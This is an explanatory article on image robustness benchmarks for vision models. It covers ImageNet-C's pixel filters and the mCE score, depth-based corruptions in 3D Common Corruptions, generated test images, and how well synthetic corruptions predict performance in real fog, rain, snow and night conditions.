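# Image robustness benchmarks built from scene depth and generated images

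## Corruption benchmarks and the terms needed to read them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "bench" or "ladle". An image robustness benchmark is a set of altered or artificial pictures that researchers use to measure how often a classifier still returns the right label. The best-known early benchmark adds noise, blur or fog to ordinary photographs with simple filters. Later ones calculate blur and fog from how far each part of the scene is from the camera, or use image-generating models to place familiar objects in unfamiliar surroundings.

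Most of this work builds on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs from the web. Its standard version has 1,000 categories, about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, which developers keep out of training and use for testing. A model's accuracy is the share of validation photographs it labels correctly, and its error is the share it mislabels. Because the validation photographs resemble the training photographs, a high score mostly shows that a model can label new photographs similar to those it was trained on. ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, mislabels 23.9% of the validation photographs. When artificial fog is added to the same photographs, it mislabels about 54%.

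### ImageNet-C

The fog figure comes from ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced this benchmark, which applies 15 filters to the ImageNet validation photographs. All 15 are pixel corruptions, meaning the program computes each distortion from the image alone, without any other information about the scene.

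- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each filter has five levels of strength, called severities, which makes 75 altered copies of every photograph and 3.75 million test images. Each copy keeps the photograph's original label because the filters don't change what object it shows. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a model handles distortions that are new to it.

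Severity numbers do not form a common scale across corruptions. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) applied ImageNet-C-type filters to another photograph collection and measured how far each result departed from its original. One of their measures was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, on which fewer decibels mean a stronger distortion. At severity 3, JPEG compression measured 26.7 decibels and fog 12.3. Elastic stretching was milder at severity 3 (18.7 decibels) than at severity 2 (12.8). A statement such as "the model fails at severity 3" therefore means little unless the reader knows the corruption.

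### Mean corruption error and accuracy drop

Some corruptions are much harder than others, and a plain average of errors would let the hard ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing by the errors of a reference model, AlexNet, a network from 2012. For a model f and a corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] ÷ [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)]

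where E(f, c, s) is the model's error on corruption c at severity s. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better.

Suppose the benchmark had only two corruptions, fog and brightness. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet's error is 81.9% in fog and 56.5% under changed brightness. ResNet-50's errors are about 54.1% and 32.2%. Its corruption errors are 54.1 ÷ 81.9, or 66%, and 32.2 ÷ 56.5, or 57%, and their average, the mCE, is 61.5. ResNet-50's mCE over all 15 corruptions is 76.7. An mCE measures error relative to AlexNet's, but it is easy to misread as an error rate. In the two-corruption case, ResNet-50 mislabels about 43% of the images.

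A model can score well on mCE just because it was more accurate to begin with. The accuracy drop corrects for this by subtracting accuracy on altered images from accuracy on unaltered ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a Relative mCE, which divides a model's increase in error by AlexNet's. Scoring by total error and scoring by the increase in error can rank the same models in opposite orders, as they do for three networks in the 2019 results. The elastic-stretching figures below are calculated from rounded ratios and are accurate to about a third of a point.

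| Model | Accuracy, unaltered (%) | Accuracy, elastic stretching (%) | Accuracy drop (points) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 35.4 | 21.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 41.9 | 27.9 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 45.1 | 31.0 | 76.7 | 105.0 |

ResNet-50 gives the most correct answers on the stretched images, so it is the best choice of the three models for use on distorted pictures. It also loses the most accuracy, and this drop is the more relevant measure of whether newer designs had become less sensitive to distortion. AlexNet has the smallest drop, partly because it has less accuracy to lose. Hendrycks and Dietterich judged robustness by this drop and concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet. Other designs of the period did improve. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on unaltered photographs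 (25.6% against 23.9%) but has a lower mCE (73.4) and Relative mCE (92.8).

Both these scores and the benchmark itself are now dated. Many current models learn from very large collections of web images, which include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that a good ImageNet-C score from such a model may reflect exposure to the test distortions during training, and that scores on the benchmark are levelling off. The request not to train on the corruptions is hard to follow when nobody has screened the training data for them. Researchers still report ImageNet-C results in 2026, mostly to compare training methods on smaller networks.

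### What a pixel filter leaves out

Motion blur, defocus and fog all depend on how far objects are from the camera. A camera that moves sideways during an exposure blurs a nearby fence but barely affects the hills behind it. A lens renders one range of distances sharply and blurs anything nearer or farther. Fog obscures distant objects more than near ones. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) point out in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* that the usual filters ignore distance and so produce unlikely images, such as a street scene with equal motion blur on the kerb and the skyline. ImageNet-C's fog varies across the image because an algorithm generates a new random cloud pattern for each photograph, but the pattern is unrelated to distance, so a thick patch may cover the nearest object.

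Filters cannot produce every change that a benchmark might test. For example, no blur, noise or fog filter can turn a photograph of a park bench into one of a bench in a swimming pool. The correct label is "bench" in both scenes, so the background is a nuisance, the field's term for a property that should not affect the label. Material, texture and weather are also nuisances. Testing them requires either many new photographs or a way to make images, and the newer benchmarks use three tools for this.

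A **depth map** records how far the part of the scene at each pixel is from the camera. Ordinary photographs come without one, so benchmark makers use a neural network to estimate it from a single image. *MapAnything* (2025) distinguishes relative depth, which gives the order of objects (the wall is behind the chair) but no absolute scale, from metric depth, which gives actual distances. Kar and colleagues used a relative-depth model, MiDaS, to extend their corruptions to ImageNet photographs. Relative depth is enough to make fog thicken towards the background, but not to calculate visibility in metres. Metric estimates have improved since then, but *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) still describes metric estimation as the harder task, because a model has to work across cameras with different lenses and distortions.

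**Diffusion models.** A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to real images, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing else remains, and a neural network learns to remove it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed process that gradually turns data into noise and a learned process that reverses it. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step, so the rough layout appears before the fine detail.

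The network receives the text prompt as a second input, which steers the process. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion, the model that several of these benchmarks use. This design passes the prompt to the network through cross-attention layers and works on a compressed version of the image to save computation. A common addition called guidance strengthens the prompt's effect. At each step, the model makes one estimate with the text and one without it, then moves further in the direction that the text shifted the estimate. Steering makes the picture more likely to match the prompt but doesn't guarantee a match. The model can also fill a blanked-out region of an existing photograph in the same way, which is useful for replacing backgrounds.

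**CLIP** is a model that scores how well an image fits a caption. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the caption. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is high when they point in nearly the same direction. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). In each batch of N pairs, training raised the scores of the N true pairs and lowered those of the N² − N mismatched ones. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a caption for every category ("a photo of a bench") and picks the category whose caption scores highest. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet this way, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training photographs.

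In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) show a generated picture of a bench in a swimming pool that CLIP mislabels as "swimming trunks". The pool seems to have influenced the label more than the bench did, although one picture can't establish that. Benchmark makers also use CLIP to select their test images, so a benchmark can end up testing the same model that helped select its images.

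### Comparing the order of models

With several benchmarks available, an obvious check is whether they put the same models in the same order. Rank correlation expresses the answer as a number from −1, for exactly opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones. In its most common form, Spearman's, one ranks n models on each benchmark, takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, and computes

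ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

For AlexNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, ranking by accuracy under elastic stretching and ranking by smallest accuracy drop gives −1.

Newer models make a less extreme example. *DINOv3* (2025) lists recent image models with their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and their ImageNet-C score, where lower is better. These are the four most accurate models with both figures:

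| Model | Accuracy (%) | Rank | ImageNet-C score | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3 | 1 | 22.7 | 2 | 1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 2 | 30.0 | 4 | 4 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 3 | 19.6 | 1 | 4 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 88.0 | 4 | 27.1 | 3 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60 ÷ 60 = 0. Among these four models, accuracy on ordinary photographs does not predict the order under corruption. Over all nine models with both figures, the correlation rises to about 0.63, partly because a clearly weaker model comes last on both lists.

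A rank correlation depends heavily on which models are included. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports mCE on ImageNet-C and on a depth-based counterpart for four standard networks (WideResNet-50, ResNet-50, VGG19 and MobileNetV2). Both benchmarks rank the networks in the same order, so the rank correlation is exactly 1. But neighbouring networks in that order are more than four points apart on either benchmark, so only a large change in scores would reorder them. Closely matched models are a harder test, and users are likely to be choosing between models like these.

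### Four positions and what divides them

Supporters of pixel corruptions argue that fast, repeatable filters already separate robust models from fragile ones without putting the label in doubt. 3D Common Corruptions uses scene depth and aims to place blur, fog and light where a real camera would record them. ImageNet-D generates test images from text prompts to get backgrounds and materials that filters cannot supply. ImageNet-E edits real photographs to change the surroundings while keeping an object that a camera recorded.

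Much of the disagreement about these benchmarks is factual. If a more realistic benchmark ranks models in the same order as ImageNet-C, it does little to help choose between them, though it may still give a better estimate of how badly they fail. Another dispute is whether the named change causes the measured drop, since adding a swimming pool to a generated image may also shrink the bench or produce an odd camera angle. The labels are also open to question, because a diffusion model prompted for a bench may draw something that no person would call one, and a classifier that answers "swimming trunks" may then not be wrong. Nearly all of these scores come from synthetic images, so it is unclear whether a model that fails on them also fails on photographs of real fog and pools.

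## The case for simple pixel corruptions

The best argument for pixel corruptions is that little can go wrong in making them. A filter starts from a photograph that people have already labelled, and noise or blur rarely changes what the photograph shows. The researcher sets the strength as a number, and anyone with the photographs and the code can recreate the test images. The filter also needs no second model. Depth-based fog lands in the wrong place if the depth estimator gets the distance to a wall wrong, and an image generator may leave out the object the image is supposed to show.

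Filters also produce test images with little effort. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Kamann and Rother, 2020) tested semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in a picture as road, car, sky and so on. It used almost 400,000 images generated from three existing photograph collections. Gathering as many photographs of real bad weather would mean waiting for the weather and labelling each picture pixel by pixel.

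Simple filters may work nearly as well as depth-based corruptions when the aim is only to compare models. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) tests object detectors, programs that draw boxes around objects, under both the ImageNet-C filters and depth-based corruptions. The detectors' average scores on the two sets correlate strongly, and the paper recommends the filters for most comparisons because they take less computing. It makes an exception for work on particular depth-based effects such as motion blur and fog, under which the detectors fail almost completely.

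Agreement between two artificial tests still leaves open whether either of them predicts how models behave in real bad weather.

### A comparison with real night, fog, rain and snow

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, put this question to the test for segmentation. All their models learned from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, taken in ordinary weather. Each model then faced two tests:

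- **Filtered photographs.** The 500 Cityscapes validation photographs, altered by each of the 15 ImageNet-C filters at severity 3. Earlier work had judged severity 1 too weak for such a test and severity 5 too strong.
- **Real conditions.** ACDC, a collection of driving photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow, in places similar to those in Cityscapes.

The main score was mean intersection over union. For one class, such as road, intersection over union is the number of pixels that both the model and the human annotator label as road, divided by the number that either labels as road. If each labels 100 pixels as road and 80 of them overlap, the result is 80 ÷ 120, or 67%. The model's score is the mean over all classes.

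Every model therefore has one score on filtered photographs, x, and one in real conditions, y. Agnihotri and colleagues compared them with Pearson's correlation:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of x and y over all models. Like rank correlation, r runs from −1 to 1, but it uses the scores themselves instead of their order. It is close to 1 when the models lie near a rising straight line on a plot of y against x.

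Agnihotri and colleagues do not state how many models they compared. Their list contains 26 pairings of an architecture with a backbone (the part that extracts features from the image), and some pairings appear twice because the researchers ran them at two image sizes. The last column below gives the usual 95% range for a correlation among 26 independent models. Several of the networks are different sizes of one design, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

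| Filter on Cityscapes | Real condition in ACDC | Pearson correlation | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

The overall result does not depend much on the choice of score. The correlations ranged from 0.782 to 0.858 with accuracy averaged over classes, and from 0.688 to 0.767 with accuracy over all pixels. A model's lowest score across the 15 filters predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its average score did.

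Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that filters are a reliable proxy for real conditions for comparing models, though not for every kind of corruption. They add that researchers therefore do not need to photograph real bad weather for this purpose. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* repeats the comparison and draws the same conclusion, but it refers readers to Agnihotri and colleagues for the details, so it is not independent confirmation.

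### Why the average can work while the fog filter fails

The individual results do not support giving up on real photographs. Users would expect a model's score under the fog filter to predict its score in real fog, but it does so poorly. This is because the filter's fog, unlike real fog, does not depend on distance. The standard brightness filter is a poor guide to scores at night because it makes photographs lighter. None of the 15 filters simulates rain. Of the four conditions in ACDC, only snow has a filter of the same name that predicts model scores well.

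The average may do better because some networks are better than others at everything. The networks range from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023), and a stronger network should score higher both on filtered photographs and in real weather, even if the two kinds of difficulty have nothing else in common. If general quality correlates at 0.87 with each score, and the remaining variation in one score is unrelated to that in the other, the two scores will correlate at 0.87 × 0.87, or 0.76, almost exactly the published figure.

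Other results make this explanation plausible. Kamann and Rother found that segmentation models with better ordinary performance were also more robust in most cases, and *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports a strong correlation between the two. Agnihotri and colleagues did not correct for performance on unaltered photographs. A partial correlation would do so:

r(real, filtered, given clean) = [r(real, filtered) − r(real, clean) × r(filtered, clean)] ÷ √[(1 − r(real, clean)²) × (1 − r(filtered, clean)²)]

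The clean score is the score on unaltered photographs. If it correlated at 0.6 with both of the other scores, controlling for it would reduce their correlation from 0.759 to 0.62, and the filters would still be informative. If it correlated at 0.8 with both, their correlation would fall to 0.33, and the filters would add little to an ordinary accuracy test.

The frost result also fits this explanation. Frost on Cityscapes predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, although the difference is uncertain with only 26 models. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that the frost filter, which lays a semi-transparent picture of frost over the photograph, may change the image in a similar way to fog. But frost might just be a better test of general model quality. Correlating every filter with every real condition would help to separate these explanations. For example, if the snow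 filter predicted performance at night as well as in snow, its correlation of 0.867 would have little to do with snow.

General quality is unlikely to be the full explanation, judging by figures from a different task. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) tested 26 models that count the people in a photograph, using 23 corruptions and four photograph collections. On one collection, ShanghaiTech A, the published errors give a rank correlation of about 0.85 between the models' order on unaltered photographs and their order under corruption. Ordinary accuracy therefore predicts most of the order, but it misses some large changes, such as P2PNet's fall from 7th place to 18th. On three of the four collections, the most accurate model on unaltered photographs was not the most accurate under corruption.

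Work on training also gives some support to the filters. *Adaptive Sensitivity Analysis for Robust Augmentation against Natural Corruptions in Image Segmentation* (2024) presents a method that trains segmentation models on altered images to make them withstand natural corruptions. Models trained only on Cityscapes photographs did better with this method than with the alternatives in ACDC's fog, rain and snow, but not at night. Training on artificial changes can therefore help in real weather, but this doesn't show that a filter can predict which of two trained models will cope better.

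Even if scores on filtered photographs correlated perfectly with scores in real weather, a user could not tell from the filtered scores alone how badly a model will fail. If every model scored exactly half as much in real weather, r would be 1, but the filtered scores would be twice as high as the real ones. The average over the filters is reasonable for a first sorting of very different models, but a developer who is choosing a model for driving in fog, or who wants to know its error rate there, needs photographs of fog.

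### From segmentation to stereo vision

Some tasks have no labelled photographs of bad weather, and researchers may then rely on the segmentation result. *DISPBENCH* (Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) does this for disparity estimation. A disparity model compares pictures from two side-by-side cameras and estimates how far each point shifts between them. Near objects shift more than distant ones, so the shift gives their distance. ACDC can't test such a model because its photographs come from a single camera.

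*DISPBENCH* therefore assumes that the correlation found for segmentation also holds for disparity estimation. Its appendix calls this "a safe assumption", in a sentence about optical flow, the related task of tracking motion between video frames. No measurement on real weather supports the assumption for disparity or optical flow. The difference between segmentation and disparity estimation could also matter, because a segmentation model may recognise a hazy road from its colour and position, while a disparity model has to find the same small detail in two pictures.

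The paper's own results give further reason for caution. The paper tested four networks on FlyingThings3D, a collection of computer-generated scenes. STTR was more accurate than the older GWCNet on unaltered scenes but less robust to artificial snow, frost and fog. It was also less robust under every corruption on KITTI, a collection of real driving photographs. The paper finds no correlation between results on filtered artificial scenes and on filtered photographs, and concludes that driving simulators can't substitute for real conditions.

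That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Only GWCNet and STTR were available in versions trained for KITTI, and two networks are too few to establish a correlation or rule one out. The argument also relies on the assumption, borrowed from segmentation, that filtered photographs represent real weather. If the finding about artificial scenes holds up, that assumption is harder to defend, because changing the scenes within one task would have altered the results, and moving to another task is a bigger change.

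### Matching filters to real weather

Researchers can replace a poor filter with a better one. To simulate darkness, Hasan and Peng multiply a photograph's exposure by 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2 and add the grainy noise that a sensor produces in low light. This is still a pixel corruption, and it simulates night better than a filter that brightens the picture.

Hasan and Peng used real photographs to set the strength of the rain and snow filters. They compared rainy and snowy photographs with clear ones, using weather-labelled training photographs from the JHU-Crowd++ collection, and looked for simple statistics that differed. They chose contrast and colour saturation for rain, and brightness and saturation for snow. They then adjusted the filters until the statistics at each of three severities fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real photographs. This rules out rain that is much greyer,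 or snow that is much whiter, than nearly all the real examples. Averaged over models, collections and severities, the resulting rain raised counting error by about 27% and the snow by about 60%.

A picture can pass this check and still look wrong, because contrast and saturation do not measure where the streaks fall, how large they are or whether they hide the people farthest away. A flat layer of fog could have the right overall contrast and still cover near and distant people equally. Hasan and Peng instead use estimated depth for their haze. They describe CrowdCC as a controlled stress test and say that its model rankings may not carry over to real weather. Nobody has yet tested whether calibrated rain and snow are better than uncalibrated versions at predicting performance in real rain and snow.

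CrowdCC also shows that a corruption can make the label wrong. In crowd counting, the label is a set of dots, one on each visible head. Seven of the 23 corruptions remove some of the heads. Cropping and added obstacles are designed to do this, but it also happens with simulated packet loss, in which part of the picture fails to arrive over a network and the decoder fills the gap. Across the settings tested, packet loss removed between 5.8% and 26.3% of the heads, with a median of 11.9%. Simulated drops and dirt on the lens removed a median of 2.8%.

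When a corruption hides people in a photograph, Hasan and Peng remove the hidden heads from the label and divide the counting error by the share of heads that remain. Suppose a photograph shows 400 people and packet loss hides 48 of them, or 12%. The corrected label is 352. A model that counts 330 is off by 22, and the adjusted error is 22 ÷ 0.88, or 25. With the original label, the error would be 70, mostly from people who are no longer visible.

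Category labels are more likely to stay correct, because a bench with a quarter of it missing is still a bench. They can still fail when blur or pixelation is strong enough to erase a small object. In segmentation, elastic stretching moves parts of the picture away from their pixel labels unless the researcher stretches the labels in the same way. The people who design a filter can usually find such cases in advance, because they know exactly what it does to each pixel and can compare the result with the original photograph.

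## The case for corruptions that follow scene depth

The ImageNet-C filters do not account for distance, which may be one reason their fog was a poor guide to performance in real fog. 3D Common Corruptions (3DCC) was designed to correct this. Kar and colleagues combine a photograph with information about the shape of the scene, then use simple optics to work out where blur, fog or light would fall. Cameras and weather follow known rules, most of which involve distance, so a program given the distances can apply those rules to pictures that people have already labelled.

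The method keeps most of the practical advantages of a filter, but its results depend on the quality of the 3D data. That quality is good for scanned rooms and much less certain for photographs from the web.

### Twenty corruptions and the data they need

3DCC contains 20 corruptions in eight groups. Three need only the image, and eight also need a depth map. The other nine need a mesh, which is a model of the scene's surfaces made of small connected polygons.

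| Group | Corruptions | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Low-light noise, ISO noise, colour quantization | Image only |
| Depth of field | Near focus, far focus | Image and depth |
| Camera motion | XY-motion blur, Z-motion blur | Image and depth |
| Video | Average bit rate, constant rate factor, bit error | Image and depth |
| Weather | 3D fog | Image and depth |
| Lighting | Flash, shadow, multi-illumination | Mesh |
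| View changes | Field of view, camera roll, camera pitch, view jitter | Mesh |
| Semantics | Occlusion, scale | Mesh with labelled objects |

The noise group consists of pixel corruptions, despite the benchmark's name. Low-light noise darkens the picture and adds grain. ISO noise imitates varying amounts of electronic noise in a camera sensor, and colour quantization reduces the number of shades. Kar and colleagues included these corruptions because they are common in practice and missing from ImageNet-C.

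Corruptions that need a mesh can be used only for places that someone has scanned, whereas those that need only a depth map can be applied to any photograph, because a neural network can estimate the depth. For their first release, Kar and colleagues applied 14 corruptions at five severities to 16,000 test images from Taskonomy, a collection of scanned building interiors, producing about 1.1 million images. For the remaining six corruptions, which change the viewpoint or the visible objects, they rendered 32,000 images from Replica, a smaller set of detailed indoor scans, and smoothly varied settings such as the roll angle.

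### Blur from focus and camera movement

To refocus an existing photograph, the program proceeds in four steps:

1. It divides the depth map into ranges, which splits the photograph into layers, like a stack of cut-outs.
2. It chooses a region to keep sharp. Near focus keeps a near part of the scene sharp, and far focus a far part.
3. It calculates how much to blur every other layer from that layer's distance to the sharp region.
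4. It blurs the layers and combines them by alpha blending, which treats the soft edge of a blurred layer as partly transparent.

Under the ordinary lens formula, a lens focused at distance f spreads a point at distance d into a spot whose width is roughly proportional to |1/d − 1/f|. With the subject in focus at 2 metres, the value is 0.25 for an object at 4 metres, 0.45 at 20 metres and 0.5 for a distant mountain. Blur therefore grows quickly just behind the subject and then levels off. The ImageNet-C defocus filter would blur the subject and all of these objects equally.

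Near and far focus can also separate sensitivity to foreground blur from sensitivity to background blur, which a uniform filter mixes together. If a bench stands in front of a hedge, far focus blurs the bench and leaves the hedge crisp, while near focus does the opposite. A classifier that fails only under near focus was probably relying on the hedge.

Refocusing images using scene depth takes little computing time. Kar and colleagues refocused 128 images of 224 × 224 pixels in 0.87 seconds on one V100 graphics processor, compared with 0.54 seconds for uniform defocus blur.

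Motion blur takes more work, because the program has to show the scene from places where the camera never was. It uses the depth map to give every pixel a position in space, producing a cloud of coloured points. It then moves a virtual camera along a short path and renders the cloud from several positions. These views have holes where they expose surfaces that the photograph didn't record, such as the wall behind a chair. An inpainting method fills the holes with plausible content, and the program blends the views into one blurred picture.

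Nearby objects blur more because they shift more in the image when the camera moves. If the camera moves sideways by b, a point at distance d shifts by F × b ÷ d pixels, where F is the focal length in pixels. With F = 500 and a movement of 2 centimetres, an object at 2 metres shifts by 5 pixels and one at 20 metres by half a pixel. XY-motion blur imitates up, down or sideways movement. Z-motion blur imitates a camera moving forwards or backwards, which leaves the centre of the picture still and spreads everything else outwards. If the camera moves forward by 10 centimetres, a point 100 pixels from the centre shifts by about 5 pixels at 2 metres and half a pixel at 20 metres.

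The inpainted content is a guess. It fills only thin strips along the edges of objects when the camera moves slightly, but the strips widen as the camera moves farther, so images at the highest severities contain the most invented content.

### Fog

For fog, Kar and colleagues use the standard optical model:

I = R × t + A × (1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

R is the value of a pixel in the clear photograph, and I is its value in fog. A is the atmospheric light, in effect the colour of the fog. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It falls as the distance d increases, and β sets how dense the fog is.

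For example, a dark coat with a brightness of 40 hangs against a wall with a brightness of 120, a difference of 80 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. In a fog with β = 0.1 per metre and A = 210, if both are 2 metres away, t is 0.82, the coat becomes 71 and the wall 136, and the difference shrinks to about 65. At 20 metres, t is 0.14 and the coat and wall become 187 and 198. They differ by only 11, and both are close to the colour of the fog. At 30 metres, only 5% of the original contrast remains.

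This is much closer to real fog than a random cloud pattern, although it assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere, and real fog often drifts in banks. *Into the Fog*, by Kirillova, Mirza and colleagues, simulates both even and uneven fog in videos to test programs that track several moving objects at once. Fog is the only weather in 3DCC.

### Light, compression and hidden objects

The lighting corruptions add lamps to a scanned scene in Blender, a 3D graphics program that calculates how their light falls on the mesh. Flash puts the lamp at the camera. Shadow puts it outside the camera's view, so that objects cast shadows into the picture, and multi-illumination uses several lamps of different brightness. A real flash lights a near chair strongly and leaves a far wall dim, because an object ten times as far away receives about a hundredth of the light. The ImageNet-C brightness corruption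 lightens both regardless of distance.

To make the video corruptions, Kar and colleagues turn a single photograph into a short video by moving a virtual camera, as they do for motion blur. They then compress or damage the video and keep one frame. The movement matters because a video format such as H.265 saves space by storing much of each frame as changes from other frames, so its errors depend on how the picture moves. Average bit rate limits the amount of data per second, constant rate factor targets a fixed level of quality, and bit error imitates a faulty transmission. Depth affects the result only indirectly, through the way objects move between frames.

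Occlusion takes the most preparation. Earlier occlusion tests usually covered random squares of the picture, which doesn't look like anything a camera would record. If the objects in a mesh are labeled, the program can choose one, such as a fridge, and search for camera positions from which a plant blocks part of it. The occlusion ratio is the number of hidden pixels divided by the number the fridge would cover if nothing stood in front of it. For changes in scale, the program also chooses an object, then moves the camera towards or away from it.

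Because the ratio is continuous, Kar and colleagues could see where recognition starts to fail. They tested two segmentation models on Replica scenes, one trained on Taskonomy and the other on Omnidata, a larger mixture of image collections. The Omnidata model was generally more robust. Its results for fridges hardly changed until half the fridge was hidden, while its results for couches fell steadily from the start. An average over all objects would not have shown this difference.

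### Matching the severities to ImageNet-C

A comparison with ImageNet-C would mean little if one benchmark simply used stronger distortions. Kar and colleagues therefore adjusted their severities using structural similarity, or SSIM, a score of how closely two images match. SSIM compares the images one small window at a time. For a window x in the original and the same window y in the altered image, it is

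SSIM(x, y) = [(2μxμy + C1) × (2σxy + C2)] ÷ [(μx² + μy² + C1) × (σx² + σy² + C2)]

The μ terms measure average brightness, the σ² terms measure contrast, and σxy measures how closely the light and dark areas of the two windows line up. C1 and C2 are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and an image's score is the average over its windows.

Some corruptions, such as motion blur, have a direct counterpart in ImageNet-C. For these, Kar and colleagues set each of the five severities so that the average SSIM over all the images equals the counterpart's. For the others, they increased the distortion in steps and kept SSIM within a similar range.

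This equalises the average change to the picture, but not how difficult the pictures are to recognise. The fog example shows how large the gap can be. If t is constant within a window, the part of the formula that measures contrast and pattern reduces to about 2t ÷ (1 + t²). Suppose half of a photograph is 2 metres away and the other half 20 metres. Depth-based fog with β = 0.1 then scores 0.98 in the near half and 0.27 in the far half, for an average of 0.62. Uniform fog with t = 0.35 has the same average.

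Uniform fog reduces the brightness difference from 80 to 28 across the whole picture. Depth-based fog reduces it to 65 in the near half and 11 in the far half. The two pictures match on this part of SSIM, but a bench in the foreground is much easier to see in the depth-based fog, and a bench in the background is harder to see. Many ImageNet photographs show the labelled object at close range, so the realistic, depth-based fog may be easier for a classifier than the uniform fog.

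The adjustment probably carries over some of ImageNet-C's unevenness. Becker and colleagues found that its fog changes a picture far more than its JPEG compression does at the same severity number. Matching each depth-based corruption to its counterpart preserves such differences. Kar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not balance the corruption types in other ways either, such as by including equal numbers of blur and noise corruptions.

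### ImageNet-3DCC

The scanned rooms of Taskonomy are of little use for testing a classifier that has to recognise a thousand kinds of object. In May 2022 the same group released a version for ImageNet, which Kar, Yeo and Zamir (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions for Object Recognition*, presented at a workshop that summer. ImageNet-3DCC applies 12 corruptions at five severities to the 50,000 validation photographs, which makes 3 million test images. *A Probabilistic Framework for Lifelong Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) describes each of the 12 in a phrase. They fall into three sets according to their use of depth:

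- **The effect varies with distance:** near focus, far focus, XY-motion blur, Z-motion blur, 3D fog and flash.
- **Depth only helps to create a moving video:** average bit rate, constant rate factor and bit error.
- **No depth:** ISO noise, low light and colour quantization.

Depth therefore plays some part in nine of the corruptions, and in six of those it determines where the effect falls. Flash is the least certain of the six because its original recipe needs a mesh, which ImageNet photographs do not have. The ImageNet version presumably uses surfaces estimated from the depth map instead. Shadow and multi-illumination are missing, as are all the view changes and both semantic corruptions.

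Results on ImageNet-3DCC are usually reported as an mCE, which weights all 12 corruptions equally, so half of the score comes from noise and video damage. A model could improve its mCE by handling grainy images better without getting better at handling fog or changes in focus. Anyone using the benchmark for its depth effects should look at those six corruptions separately.

### Does predicted depth work well enough?

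ImageNet-3DCC uses depth predicted by MiDaS. Kar and colleagues used Replica, whose scans provide the true depth, to test how much MiDaS's mistakes matter. They generated 1,280 corrupted images with true depth and again with MiDaS depth, using three of the corruptions, and without first training MiDaS on Replica. One baseline model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. The researchers concluded that predicted depth is an effective substitute for true depth and expected better estimators to improve the match.

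A correlation of 0.79 means the errors on one version account for about 62% of the variation in the errors on the other. Some of this agreement would exist even with poor depth estimates, because both versions start from the same photograph and a cluttered room is difficult in either. The Replica test also used only indoor scenes, so it gives no direct evidence of how well MiDaS handles the birds in flight, ships and close-ups of insects in ImageNet.

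Correlation also cannot detect an error that makes every distance too large by the same factor, as long as the model's errors rise and fall together. For fog, such an error matters. As Kirillova and colleagues point out, MiDaS estimates relative inverse depth, with an unknown scale and an unknown shift. Its output q is related to the true distance d by

q = s/d + c

where s and c are unknown. (Inverse depth is large for near objects and approaches zero for distant ones.) The table shows what different mistakes would do to the earlier fog example, in which the original brightness difference is 80 and β is 0.1.

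| Depth used by the program | Difference at 2 m | Difference at 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65 | 11 |
| All distances doubled | 54 | 1 |
| All distances halved | 72 | 29 |
| Inverse depth too high by 0.05 | 67 | 29 |
| Inverse depth too high by 0.05, β raised to 0.11 | 65 | 27 |

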